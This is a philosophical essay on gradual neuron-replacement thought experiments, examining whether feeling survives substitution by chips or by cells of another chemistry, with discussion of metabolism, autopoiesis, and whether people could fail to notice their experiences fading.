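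Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, use far less energy than conventional ones. Thagard describes two from the 2010s: IBM's TrueNorth, which had a million artificial neurons and ran on 70 milliwatts, and Intel's Loihi, which had about 131,000. Artificial neurons in such chips send spikes only when necessary, and the chips can learn through local changes. They therefore reproduce firing and a simple form of change with use. They don't reproduce the roles of glial cells or various neurotransmitters, and they don't release nitric oxide, burn glucose or rebuild themselves. But their designers wanted efficient computers, so these gaps are weak evidence of what engineers could achieve if they tried to replace a living neuron.

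The energy that artificial substitutes would need is a serious obstacle to replacing a real person's brain. It matters less in a thought experiment where the surgeon has unlimited skill and energy. It would still matter if the extra power or space they needed made the substitutes too slow, because they would then behave differently from neurons.

### An approximation within the brain's own noise

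Cao accepts that organisational invariance could still be true despite all these objections. But the principle would then apply to little besides other living brains, and nobody could use it to argue that Ruth still feels shaky at the end of the series.

Chalmers also denies that the substitutes have to be exact. Godfrey-Smith reports that Chalmers answered him with a passage from *The Conscious Mind*, in which Chalmers claims that for duplicating cognitive capacities "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Biological systems are noisy, so a system's response on a given occasion falls somewhere within a range of possible responses. If the substitute's response falls within the same range, the original could just as well have produced it.

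Godfrey-Smith replies that this compares only single operations. A neuron's activity continually alters the rules it follows, so small departures compound. He also regards the noise as one more functional difference between living systems and computers, not as a reason to lower the standard for a duplicate.

Staying within the band is certainly not enough. Suppose that a neuron responds to some input by firing half the time, and that its substitute fires every time. Each of the substitute's responses is one the neuron might have given, but the neuron would almost never fire a hundred times in a row (the chance is about one in 10³⁰). The substitute has to match how often the neuron gives each response, and how those frequencies change with use. So the rule for each component has to specify a probability for each possible next state:

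P(sᵢ(t + 1) | s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

If the substitutes matched these probabilities exactly, compounding would not be a problem. Ruth's life might go differently after the replacement, but only in ways it might have gone anyway. If the probabilities for the whole system are off by up to ε at each step, then after n steps the probability of some course of events could be off by as much as nε. With enough steps, this bound no longer limits the error, even if ε is very small.

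But this is the worst case, and errors need not build up if the system corrects them. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who stresses that biological systems keep functioning in much the same way despite constant internal and external disturbances. If Ruth's mixture of neurons and devices could do this too, small errors might fade. Chalmers's reply is therefore reasonable, but it depends on an unproven engineering claim.

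Small functional differences don't make Joe's case less puzzling either. If he complains of a throbbing headache a few milliseconds late and feels only a twinge, he is still badly wrong about his pain. Godfrey-Smith himself says that an experience differs only slightly if the process behind it lasts a millisecond longer. His objection therefore depends on larger functional differences. He expects the person's brain to work more and more differently as the replacement continues, and their behaviour to change too. If so, nobody would be in Joe's position, because anyone whose experience had faded that much would no longer be a functional isomorph of the original person.

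### The dilemma of grain

Godfrey-Smith's more basic objection is that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't really make sense. Functional similarity comes in degrees and depends on how detailed the description is. Two computers running the same word processor do the same thing under a description that ignores speed, but not under one that includes it.

The objection can be reconstructed as a dilemma for the replacement argument. If its defenders describe neurons coarsely, perhaps only by when they fire, a chip may well duplicate them, but the naturalist will say that this description omits what matters to feeling. If defenders describe neurons finely enough to include taking in glucose, making ATP and rebuilding membranes, a duplicate has to do all of this too. It would then be metabolising, so the replacement could not show that feeling survives without metabolism.

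To avoid this problem, defenders need a grain between these extremes and a reason for choosing it. The neuron isn't obviously the right unit because, as Cao notes, signals within a single branch of a neuron can release chemical messengers while rarely affecting the rest of the cell. A more principled approach is to look for a causally closed description, one whose states are enough to determine which of those states come next. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay on an online forum, discusses whether a description of the brain's spikes would be causally closed.

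The test can be stated precisely. Let x and y be detailed states of the brain, let π(x) be the coarse description of x, and let F(x) be the detailed state that follows x for a given input. The coarse description is causally closed if, for every input:

π(x) = π(y) implies π(F(x)) = π(F(y))

A coarse description of the brain is closed if any two brains that match under it go on matching when they receive the same input. A description that includes only spikes is almost certainly not closed. If Chintaluri and Vogels are right, two neurons could have fired at the same times but have different amounts of ATP, so that one fires next and the other doesn't. Adding a metabolic variable solves this problem, but nitric oxide, temperature and hormones would need variables too, and nobody knows whether the list would end before it included most of the cell's chemistry.

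But even a substitute that matched a very long list wouldn't have to metabolise. Causal closure requires it to have states that play the same part in determining what comes next, but a state that plays ATP's part doesn't have to be an amount of ATP. In the simulated network, it was a number in a computer. So a very detailed description can leave out self-production, even though one as coarse as "it feeds and repairs itself" includes it. The two sides disagree about which of a neuron's effects to count and how finely to describe them.

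### Whether behaviour can settle the grain

Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any circumstances. This choice isn't arbitrary, and it rules out some details that clearly don't affect behaviour, such as the brain's greyish-pink colour, which is Cao's example of a property that isn't functional.

Godfrey-Smith answers that behaviour, too, can be described more or less precisely. After the replacement, Ruth might reach for her sugary drink a few milliseconds later than she would have without it, or with her hand a millimetre higher. Whether this is the same behaviour depends on how precisely we describe it, so we can't use her behaviour to decide which level of precision is right.

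"Any circumstances" also covers a great deal. Caffeine makes people more alert by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical that cells produce as they break down ATP. For coffee to affect Ruth as it used to, her substitute parts have to respond to caffeine. They also have to respond to alcohol, fever, carbon monoxide and every anaesthetic. Many of these act on details of a cell's chemistry, so a description that fixes her behaviour in all circumstances has to be very fine-grained. Chalmers could exclude unusual circumstances, but he would then need a principled way to decide which ones are unusual.

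It is also unclear what counts as behaviour. A brain that runs on electricity produces no carbon dioxide, so Ruth's breath would change during the series. Chalmers presumably has speech and movement in mind. That is a sensible choice for someone who thinks minds exist to guide action. But it means metabolism matters only through its effects on speech and movement, which a naturalist has no reason to accept.

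The best defence of the proposal is that Joe's case requires only enough of the original organisation for him to go on judging that his headache is throbbing, not a perfect copy. That judgement probably doesn't depend on exact timing to the millisecond or on every molecule of nitric oxide. Preserving that much organisation is much easier than the kind of replacement that Godfrey-Smith and Cao argue against. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, but has more serious doubts about reproducing everything a typical brain does. Judging one's own headache in the middle of a basketball game may not be specific enough for her optimism to apply.

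### Conscious life with a different chemistry

In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that probably only another biological neuron could match a neuron in everything relevant to behaviour. They also grant that humanlike consciousness might need something very like a human brain. But they don't think this counts against substrate flexibility, because other conscious beings might not be humanlike.

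Pober and Schwitzgebel start from the size of the observable universe, which contains around a trillion galaxies. In one survey, scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one for every billion galaxies, which still gives a thousand species that are "behaviourally sophisticated", meaning capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.

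These species are unlikely to share a single chemistry. Life on Earth builds proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids, but one search found thousands of alternative sets that were also optimal in certain respects. Living things in sulphuric acid instead of water might use silicon widely within their carbon-based molecules. Silicon could probably not replace carbon as the backbone of those molecules, and some researchers consider life built that way almost certainly impossible.

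Cosmologists assume, unless they find evidence to the contrary, that Earth has no privileged position in the universe. In the final step, Pober and Schwitzgebel similarly assume that humans aren't privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings when it comes to consciousness. If there were 1,000 behaviourally sophisticated species and only 2 per cent were conscious, humans would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 per cent were, there would be 200 conscious species, and it would be surprising if all of them had our chemistry.

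The appeal to luck is questionable, because only conscious beings can wonder whether they are lucky to be conscious. Everyone who asked would find that they were conscious, however rare consciousness was. Pober and Schwitzgebel's appeal to symmetry is a better argument. They argue that if some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, the non-conscious ones should lack some important ability, and that there is no reason to expect every species with a different chemistry to lack one.

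This is a plausible case for substrate flexibility, but it has little bearing on Ruth. Every species in the argument is alive, and presumably each has some kind of metabolism. Seth could accept that all thousand species are conscious and still hold that only living things are. Pober and Schwitzgebel add that neither Seth nor Godfrey-Smith gives clear positive reasons to treat self-production or metabolism as a strict requirement.

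Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about silicon chips. Pober thinks we should assume that current chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to believe otherwise, since we make the same assumption about any other material. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept consciousness in materials other than our own, we have no good reason to exclude a particular one if it can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. The argument from alien life can't settle this, because the aliens have a metabolism with a different chemistry from ours, while a chip has no metabolism.

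## Replacing one metabolism with another

A chip has no metabolism, but a surgeon could in principle use parts that have one. Suppose the surgeon operates on the original Ruth again, this time replacing her cells with cells whose chemistry is unlike that of any life on Earth. Each new cell takes in fuel, makes its own molecules, maintains its own membrane and sends its neighbours the same signals as the cell it replaces. This series, a reconstruction like the earlier one, uses only process-preserving replacements.

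For most of the series Ruth needs two kinds of food, because her old cells burn glucose and her new cells burn something else. By the end she needs only the new fuel. If the surgeon has matched the two fuels well, the new one runs low when she misses a meal, and she says she feels shaky. In the earlier series, the signals for low glucose ended up tracking a number in a computer, but here they track a real shortage, and Ruth will die if she ignores them for long enough. She therefore meets the condition set by a naturalist who thinks that fear requires something to lose.

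However skilled the surgeon is, a new cell with a different chemistry can't both make what the old cell made and produce itself, as a reader explains in a comment on Schwitzgebel's essay *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*. One of Ruth's old cells made human proteins, and in doing so it made itself. A new cell that made human proteins would be building parts for some other kind of cell, while one that made its own kind of molecule would produce itself but no longer make human proteins. The commenter sees no reason why a system that produced itself differently shouldn't be conscious, though its consciousness might be very different from ours.

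### Four views of what has to survive

Naturalists who agree that Ruth feels nothing after the fifth stage of the first series may disagree about the second series, because they now have to say which feature of living cells mattered. The table lists four possible requirements for feeling and three kinds of substitute. "Yes" means the requirement gives no reason to deny that Ruth feels shaky at the end.

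| What feeling requires | Cells with a non-carbon chemistry | Machines that repair themselves with ready-made parts | Devices that only send the right signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon chemistry | No | No | No |
| Self-production in any chemistry | Yes | No | No |
| Self-maintenance of any physical kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right control signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the naturalists discussed so far insists that feeling requires carbon. Seth rejects "carbon chauvinism" and thinks that living systems of another chemistry might well support the kind of activity he considers important. Godfrey-Smith says he isn't arguing that particular elements and molecules must matter, since some may be easier to replace than others. He does require living activity, and adds that creating it artificially would take a different route from familiar AI and robotics. Both therefore seem closest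 to the view that feeling requires self-production in some chemistry or other.

This is a problem for Seth's strong version of biological naturalism, which says consciousness depends on living material itself. Ruth's new cells are made of different material. If she still feels shaky, the old and new cells must share whatever feeling depends on, and the most obvious candidate is a pattern of activity, such as making their own parts and boundary. A functionalist could call that pattern a function, though a very demanding one. Seth leaves open what counts as a living system, so he doesn't say which properties the new cells would need to share with the old ones.

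Seth introduces his case for biological naturalism with a line from the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." The line describes an activity without naming any chemicals, so it fits self-production in any chemistry. It may also fit a machine that has to keep repairing itself, because it doesn't specify which kind of activity is enough.

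Damasio requires nerves in contact with a living interior. Ruth still has both, so he has less reason to object to this series than to the first. Solms requires only a certain kind of regulation, so he belongs in the last row of the table and is not a biological naturalist in Seth's sense.

Godfrey-Smith also gives a reason to doubt that staying alive is all that matters. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in a den, ambushing prey, but to mate he has to leave and face the dangers outside. If he stays, he can keep himself alive but will have no offspring. Godfrey-Smith uses the example against theories that base everything on prediction, but it is also relevant to theories that base feeling on self-maintenance. Some of the strongest human feelings, such as love for a child, lead people to put themselves at risk.

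### What counts as a metabolism

Whether a substitute preserves Ruth's metabolism depends on what "metabolism" means. Boden (1998) distinguishes three senses in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*. She asks whether metabolism is necessary for life and says little about feeling.

In the weakest sense, a system metabolises if it needs energy to go on existing. A computer program meets this condition because it stops when the computer loses power. In a stronger sense, a system metabolises if it has its own supply of energy and uses it to power its behaviour. In the middle of the twentieth century, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two robot "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, which moved around the floor and interrupted what they were doing to recharge their batteries. They had a metabolism in this stronger sense, but they did not build or repair their own bodies.

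Biologists use "metabolism" in a more demanding sense, in which an organism uses energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to act. It has to make new molecules, store energy for when it can't collect any, and get rid of waste. Ruth loses metabolism in this sense during the first series, even if she ends up with a battery she has to keep charged. She keeps her metabolism in the second series.

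Boden applies the same test to artificial hands, pacemakers and other prostheses. A person may control an artificial hand so easily that it feels like part of the body, but the hand isn't alive, because it has no metabolism of its own. By this standard, the first series gradually turns Ruth into a collection of prostheses, while the second gives her new living tissue.

The biologist's sense also excludes simulations. Boden describes *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game whose inhabitants, called norns, have a simulated body chemistry of 255 substances. They get hungry, react to toxins and learn from reward and punishment. Boden says the norns neither enjoy nor suffer anything, and that there is no actual glucose or metabolism. Milan Zeleny's earlier simulation had a membrane that formed and repaired itself according to about twenty rules. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists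 who introduced the idea of autopoiesis, didn't count such models as alive, because nothing in them produces itself in physical space. Someone who thinks feeling requires only the right control signals can't use the lack of a physical metabolism to deny that norns feel, so they have to say the norns' regulation is too simple.

It is unclear how far the chemistry could depart from ours. Boden thinks that it need not be based on carbon in principle, but that carbon may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules. She also reports Eric Drexler's argument that any alien biochemistry would have to work somewhat like ours, with molecules that drift until they meet others of a matching shape. According to Seth, the closest people have come to designing a self-producing system is modifying existing cells. If only carbon can support self-production, requiring self-production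 would in practice exclude the same substitutes as requiring carbon, although for a different reason.

Maturana and Varela's definition is stricter than Boden's in that it requires a system to produce its own boundary. They wouldn't count a network of reactions in a test tube as autopoietic, because the glass holds it together. Suppose the surgeon puts the new chemistry into tiny plastic capsules that let the right molecules in and out. The contents would feed and rebuild themselves, but a factory would have made each capsule. This seems a good reason to deny that the capsules are autopoietic, but it is much harder to see why a factory-made wall should stop Ruth feeling shaky.

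### A robot that orders its own spare parts

Schwitzgebel thinks even a robot could be autopoietic in a minimal sense. The robot in his essay runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. If one of its three processors breaks down, it can eject that one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks.

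The obvious objection is that the robot doesn't make its own parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people can't make certain vitamins and amino acids either, and sometimes order them online. The robot's new leg could also arrive in three pieces for the robot to join. He doesn't accept that self-production must be continuous, but if it must be, the robot could live in acid that constantly eats away its shell, so it has to keep coating itself with lacquer. He also sees no clear reason to require self-maintenance at several levels, as in a human body, where cells maintain themselves too.

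A naturalist can press the first objection further by citing Bich and Arnellos's *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, which argues that autopoiesis requires self-production and inherent instability. The paper adds that autopoiesis is possible only where things transform one another as molecules do. Ruth's body turns the amino acids in her lunch into new proteins, some of which help make more proteins. The robot's leg, by contrast, is already a leg when it arrives. Joining three pieces makes little difference, because a factory has already done nearly all the manufacturing.

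But this is a difference of degree. Engineers could give the robot more and more of the factory's work, until it made legs from metal ore and also made the tools for making them. A naturalist would then have to say how much of this work a system must do for itself before it can feel anything. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should require autopoiesis at all.

### Kleiner's dilemma

The robot is one example of a more general problem. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may be unique to living things only by accident. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI, and some build chips whose activity varies continuously, as a neuron's does. If self-maintenance gave living things an advantage, it might be useful in machines too.

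Kleiner argues that this leaves naturalists with a dilemma. If they name a specific property, such as prediction or self-repair, they may soon have to accept that some machines are alive. If they avoid this by always choosing a property that machines don't yet have, their theory has to change whenever engineers build machines that have it.

Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism without mentioning life. He starts from a generalised functionalism, which holds that being able to feel pain means having an organisation that some mathematical description captures. The description must meet three conditions: every organism that can feel pain must fit a description of the relevant kind, no such organism may consist of parts that each fit one separately, and some set of sensory inputs must produce pain whenever it occurs, with no pain otherwise. Biological naturalism is the claim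 that no description meets all three. Engineers generally need a description of what they are building, so on this view nothing they built would be conscious simply because it fitted that description.

This avoids the dilemma, but the definition no longer has much to do with biology. A soldier may not feel a wound until the battle is over, even though the signals from it have hardly changed. If that shows that no set of inputs always produces pain, Kleiner's third condition fails and biological naturalism is true by this definition, regardless of what soldiers are made of. The definition also doesn't settle what happens to Ruth. It implies that fitting a description can't guarantee feeling, but not that a person with the new chemistry would lack it.

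A better answer begins with the structure of the naturalist's argument. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports a version by the philosopher Leonard Dung:

1. Only living systems can have some feature F.
2. F is necessary for consciousness.
3. So only living systems can be conscious.

Kleiner's examples and Schwitzgebel's robot count against the first premise but not the second, and only the second matters to the replacement argument. If feeling requires self-production, Ruth feels nothing after the fifth stage of the first series, even if a sufficiently advanced robot could produce itself and feel something. A naturalist can therefore accept that such a robot is possible and call it alive. Seth comes close to this when he says that artificial consciousness would need machines that are "in some relevant sense alive". Someone who dislikes calling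 a robot alive can give up the claim about life and keep the claim about self-production.

The second premise still needs support, and according to both Dung and the essay, Seth doesn't provide it. Schwitzgebel demands a reason to exclude any particular material. A naturalist can reply that self-production isn't a material, and that silicon that produced itself would meet the requirement. This explains why the naturalist treats the new cells and the chips differently, but not why self-production should be required.

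Another commentary on Seth, *Diverse Intelligence*, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what can be conscious. Ruth is a hybrid of this kind partway through the first series. But hybrids show only that a limit would be hard to locate, not that there isn't one.

### The molecules that Ruth was already replacing

Ruth's cells were breaking down old molecules and making new ones long before she met the surgeon, and presumably this never changed how pain or hunger felt to her.

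Chalmers argues from this turnover that if experience depended on details below the level of function, it might already be changing without anybody noticing. Evolution would tend to keep a neuron's function stable, but there is no similar reason for its other properties to stay the same. So he thinks the only principled place to draw a line is the functional level.

This argument works well against anyone who ties feeling to fine chemical detail. For example, the mix of fats in a cell's membrane depends partly on diet. Few people think a headache feels different after a month of eating fish instead of butter, provided the neurons work as before.

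But natural selection strongly favours preserving metabolism, because a cell that stops metabolising dies, so metabolism is not one of the properties that drift while a neuron's function stays the same. The naturalist's distinction between changes that metabolism survives and changes that end it is no more arbitrary than a distinction at the functional level. Turnover doesn't count even against the view that feeling requires carbon, since the body replaces carbon compounds with other carbon compounds.

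Turnover gives some support to the second series because it shows that a living process can continue while its matter comes and goes, and as far as anyone can tell, feeling continues too. The surgeon also changes the kind of matter, and that has no natural precedent.

### Whether it matters who does the replacing

A naturalist might object that turnover and surgery also differ in that Ruth's body carries out the first and a surgeon the second. This objection is a reconstruction, but it has some basis in how biologists think about life. Boden describes self-organisation as order that comes from the system's own character, often in interaction with its surroundings, rather than from an outside force or designer. Eating and healing fit this description, unlike an operation.

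To test the objection, suppose the surgeon stops operating and instead adds unfamiliar building blocks to Ruth's meals, a little more each year, and her cells use them to make the molecules of the new chemistry. This may well be chemically impossible, but if it worked, Ruth would change her own chemistry by the same activity that has always kept her alive. Maturana and Varela allow for something similar when they say that people could create a living system. They have in mind setting up conditions in which it would form itself, not assembling it molecule by molecule.

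Suppose another Ruth did have the operations. At noon today, the two women's cells are identical and doing the same things, and both women say they feel shaky. If only one of them does feel shaky, the reason must lie in the past, because nothing about them differs in the present. Some properties do depend on the past, such as whether a banknote is a perfect forgery or the real thing. But it would be strange if Ruth had to know who installed her cells before she could tell whether her head hurt.

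Boden makes a related point about definitions of life that require an evolutionary history. Under such a definition, a lion that God had created directly would not be alive, even if it behaved like any other lion. Boden finds it counterintuitive to look outside an organism for a condition of its being alive, and it seems at least as odd to look outside a person for a condition of their being in pain.

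So the objection doesn't give a naturalist a good reason to reject the second series. It is stronger against the end of the first, where external machines replace the neurons' worn-out parts. That difference persists, because Ruth's neurons still depend on the machines.

Even there, timing is a problem, because a twinge of pain can last a second, while a neuron takes hours or days to replace many of its proteins. If two neurons send the same signals during that second, but one will later repair itself and a machine will repair the other, it is hard to see how the later repairs could affect whether the twinge hurts. Boden thinks a frozen spore's metabolism might stop for a while without the spore being dead, so even being alive may not require self-production at every moment.

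A naturalist could answer by appealing to a faster process. Seth describes a proposal by Nick Lane, who traces feeling to the electrical potential across a cell's membrane. In bacteria, metabolism constantly maintains this potential, which reflects the cell's condition in relation to its surroundings. In more complex creatures, Lane gives a similar role to the electromagnetic fields of mitochondria, and he thinks anaesthetics disrupt the processes that generate them. These fields change quickly enough to affect a twinge. But if feeling depends on the field itself, a device that generated the same field might support feeling just as well, even if it never rebuilt its parts. Seth groups field theories with the weak version of biological naturalism, in which function and material remain separate.

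The naturalist could instead deny that a twinge is complete in itself. One second of running counts as part of a marathon only because of the hours before and after it, and a second of pain may likewise depend on the living process before and after it. But then whether Ruth's head hurts now would depend partly on what her cells did this morning and what they will do tonight.

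## Whether a person would notice their feelings fading

Ruth is presumably the best judge of whether her head hurts. The replacement argument relies on this idea in its noticing premise, which is that a rational, attentive person could not be badly wrong about their own experience. Without that premise, a biological naturalist could accept that Joe complains of a throbbing headache while feeling only a twinge, and the argument would fail.

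Chalmers supports the premise with everyday cases in which experience and functioning decline together. A dog's experience of colour is less rich than a person's, for example, and a dog is also worse at telling colours apart. But these cases can't show what would happen to experience if functioning stayed the same, because functioning declines in all of them.

People can be wrong about their experience by missing a feeling they have or by believing they have one they don't. Joe's error is closer to the second kind, because he believes his headache is much worse than it is. Many real examples of poor self-knowledge are of the first kind, so they are weaker precedents for Joe than they first appear.

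### Trusting people who are partly replaced

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that the argument is meant to persuade people who doubt that Robot, the silicon isomorph at the end of the series, feels anything. Robot reports a throbbing headache just as the original person did, and anyone who believed that report wouldn't need the argument. So the audience must already distrust what Robot says about its experience, yet the argument requires them to trust Joe, who says the same things and has a partly silicon brain.

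Schwitzgebel numbers the series from Entity 0, who has no chips, to Entity N, who is Robot. Entity N − 1 differs from Robot by one neuron, so anyone who distrusts Robot should distrust that entity too. Experience might have disappeared well before that point, so he picks two entities nearer the middle, Entity I and Entity J, who differ only slightly. If Robot feels nothing, it is reasonable to assume that Entity J feels nothing, but not that Entity I feels nothing. The audience then has reason to distrust Entity J's reports, and it's unclear why a few more living neurons should make Entity I's reports trustworthy. One could start with the original person and extend trust along the series, or start with Robot and extend distrust back towards the person, and he sees no clear reason to prefer either.

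Joe's mistake is stranger than Robot's because Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious. But this difference doesn't explain why having a little experience should be enough to make someone's reports about it accurate.

It also wouldn't help to insist that introspection, the process by which people judge their own experience, is never wrong. On that view, Robot isn't introspecting when it describes its headache, because it has no experience to introspect. The audience would then need a reason to believe that Joe is introspecting and not doing whatever Robot does.

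### How the mistake could arise

Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be mistaken. Suppose, as a simplification, that one part of the brain introspects by querying other parts and forming judgements from the signals they return. His example is vision, but the same reasoning applies to thirst. If a surgeon replaces the region that normally makes Ruth thirsty, the substitute returns the same signal to each query as the original would have. Ruth then judges that she is thirsty whether or not the substitute produces any thirst.

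He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns red light into green. A person with excellent eyesight would say the tree was green, and nobody would be surprised. Similarly, introspection could be reliable in ordinary life and still fail when someone arranges for it to receive the same signals from a different source.

Real introspection is surely messier, as Schwitzgebel admits, but the objection still holds. However Ruth judges her thirst, she relies on signals that the replacement preserves. The set-up guarantees that she won't report a change, so her report that she is as thirsty as ever is no evidence that she still feels thirst.

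A defender can reply that the argument rests on how very odd nature would be if a rational person could be so wrong about their own thirst, not on her report as evidence. Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if everyone in the series were conscious and right about it. But the argument is aimed at people who suspect that nature is inelegant in this respect, and it gives them no reason to change their minds. He objects only to this route to the conclusion, since he reaches a similar one to Chalmers's by the argument from alien species.

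The dancing qualia argument, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and its silicon duplicate, has the same weakness. The switch might swap the circuit that handles introspection. Both versions would then reach the same judgement, and the person would have no concept or memory they could use to notice the difference. Schwitzgebel compares this to blinking and then seeing a slightly different shade of maroon without noticing. He accepts that a change from red to green is much larger, but thinks the explanation for missing it would be similar.

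Aides argues in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* that a person might notice switching between neural and silicon circuits. If brains involve randomness, the two circuits could drift into different states while both are running, and alternating between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. Similarly, a video that alternates frames from two slightly different films could look wrong even if each film looks fine by itself. But this could also happen if both circuits were made of living neurons. The person would be noticing a mismatch in the signals, which would not show whether silicon feels different.

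### Patients who deny that they are blind

People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, which seems to show that a conscious person can believe they are having experiences that they aren't. Chalmers replies that these patients aren't fully rational. When damage impairs the way someone forms beliefs, he writes, "anything goes", and the person might as well believe that they are Napoleon. But Joe, the person in Chalmers's thought experiment, reasons normally and makes perfect sense in conversation.

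*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Block's objection to the claim that Joe is healthy. Block objects that the processes by which Joe judges his experience are misfiring completely, which sounds like a pathology. Chalmers answers that these processes must be working as well as the original person's, because Joe's functional organisation is the same. But this assumes that whether a process is working properly depends only on its functional organisation, and Block thinks the argument isn't entitled to that assumption.

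Joe's introspection could be healthy and still be inaccurate, just as a fuel gauge in perfect condition can give the wrong reading because someone has connected it to another car's tank. Whether either is faulty depends on whether "faulty" refers to its workings or to its accuracy.

Mogensen has some sympathy for the objection, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument, since something bizarre is clearly happening to Joe. He also thinks Chalmers needs to explain why Joe is much harder to accept than patients with Anton syndrome, who actually exist. One possible explanation is that these patients' mistaken belief that they can see is easy to detect, because they walk into furniture and a doctor can easily establish that they can't see. No doctor could establish that Joe's headache was mild, so his mistake is much harder to detect, though it's less obvious that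 this makes the mistake less likely.

Some theories allow a mismatch between experience and judgement even in healthy people. Mogensen describes Lamme's theory of vision, on which local activity at the back of the brain can be enough for a visual experience. That activity need not be available for introspection, so someone might see something without being able to report it. One could make a similar argument about feeling from Damasio and colleagues' suggestion that feeling begins in the brainstem, while the cortex connects it with thinking. If they are right, a feeling could perhaps occur without the matching thought. But Joe's case would require the reverse, a thought without the matching feeling.

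### Changes that people fail to see

Seth objects that a person's experience can change without the person noticing. He cites research on change blindness, in which people miss large changes in front of them. In one well-known experiment, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. While they talked, two people carried a door between them, and a different person took the stranger's place. Many of the pedestrians kept giving directions as if nothing had happened.

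*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* points out that this objection doesn't apply to Joe, because he is wrong about how much his head hurts now. The essay also replies that people typically miss changes they aren't attending to, but the person in the dancing qualia argument is watching the apple closely when it turns from red to blue.

The strength of the reply about attention depends on what counts as attending to something. The pedestrians were presumably attending to the stranger, though perhaps not to the shape of the stranger's nose. But the dancing qualia argument describes someone who stares at a single colour and fails to notice when it changes completely, and nobody in these experiments does that.

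Slow changes are easier to miss. People who lose their hearing over many years sometimes think everyone else has started to mumble. If Ruth's operations took twenty years, she might have trouble remembering whether hunger used to feel worse. But that failure of memory wouldn't explain why she thought her hunger was unbearable today if she hardly felt it.

Mogensen suggests another reason someone like Joe might not notice his experiences fading. When people try to examine their experience of an apple, they usually end up examining the apple. On a weak version of this idea, it is rare or difficult to notice anything about an experience except what it represents. If Joe's experiences represented the same things as the original person's and were degraded only in some other way, it would not be baffling that he didn't notice.

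This doesn't fit Chalmers's description, in which Joe sees pink instead of red. It is also hard to apply to pain. A throbbing headache and a mild one might represent the same event in the same part of the head, but the easiest thing to notice about a pain is usually how much it hurts.

### Heartbeats, emotions and moods

Most of the discussion so far has been about colours. If people are worse at judging their feelings than at judging what they see, the premise that they would notice a change will be weakest for feelings, which matter most to a biological naturalist.

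People are often poor judges of their own bodies. In a common test, they count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, while a machine records the true number. The score is:

accuracy = 1 − |recorded − counted| / recorded

On a heartbeat-counting test, someone whose heart beats 70 times in a minute and who counts 50 beats scores 0.71, while someone with the same heart rate who feels nothing could count seconds instead, reach 60 and score 0.86. People can therefore score well by knowing roughly how fast hearts beat, even if they cannot feel their own. Another test asks people whether a series of tones is in time with their heartbeat. It is harder to pass by guessing, but people have to attend to a sound and to their body at once.

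Even a perfect test of this kind would have little bearing on the noticing premise, because a heartbeat isn't an experience. Someone can misjudge their heart rate and still be right about how anxious they feel. Likewise, a person with diabetes who doesn't realise their glucose is low may be right that they don't feel shaky.

Alexithymia is more relevant because it is a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. A man with alexithymia might know that he feels terrible after a phone call with his brother but not know whether he is angry or sad. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that ask people how well they understand their emotions, but someone who misreads their emotions without realising it could get a normal score. High scores may also partly reflect anxiety or low mood.

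It is also unclear whether the man has trouble recognising emotions that are as distinct as anyone's, or whether his emotions really are vague and he perceives them correctly. Either way, he knows that he feels bad and that he isn't sure why. Hungry Joe, by contrast, feels only a faint emptiness but says he is starving and has no such doubts.

Moods seem to be better examples of ordinary people being wrong about what they feel. Someone can be irritable all afternoon and sincerely deny it until a friend lists the people they have snapped at. Perhaps they felt irritable without realising it, or perhaps they were only quick to snap and felt nothing unusual until the friend brought it up. But even if they did feel irritable, they missed a feeling they had, and their friend could tell from their behaviour.

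A closer match for Joe would be someone who believed they had a strong feeling when they didn't. For example, a nervous patient might cry out when the drill touches a completely numb tooth. The dentist explains that the tooth can't be causing pain and starts again, and the patient agrees that it was only the vibration. The patient may have mistaken fear and vibration for pain, or may have been in real pain until the explanation calmed them down. If it was a mistake, the dentist corrected it by explaining, whereas nothing anyone said could correct Joe.

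### Severe pain

It seems much harder to be wrong about severe pain than about a mood. But two claims about severe pain are easy to confuse. Let P mean that someone is in severe pain, and J that they sincerely judge that they are:

P → J: anyone in severe pain judges that they are.

J → P: anyone who judges that they are in severe pain is right.

Everyday life strongly supports P → J, the claim that someone in pain will judge that they are in pain, at least for people who are awake and able to think. Someone with a kidney stone doesn't need to introspect carefully to know that it hurts, because the pain takes over their attention and makes them do almost anything to stop it. But the replacement argument needs J → P, the claim that someone who judges that they are in pain really is, because Joe makes the judgement without the pain.

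There is also some reason to believe J → P. Apart from cases like the numb tooth, it is hard to think of anyone who was calmly and lastingly convinced that they were in agony when they felt only a twinge. If people made this mistake, we would expect them to discover it by paying attention to the pain.

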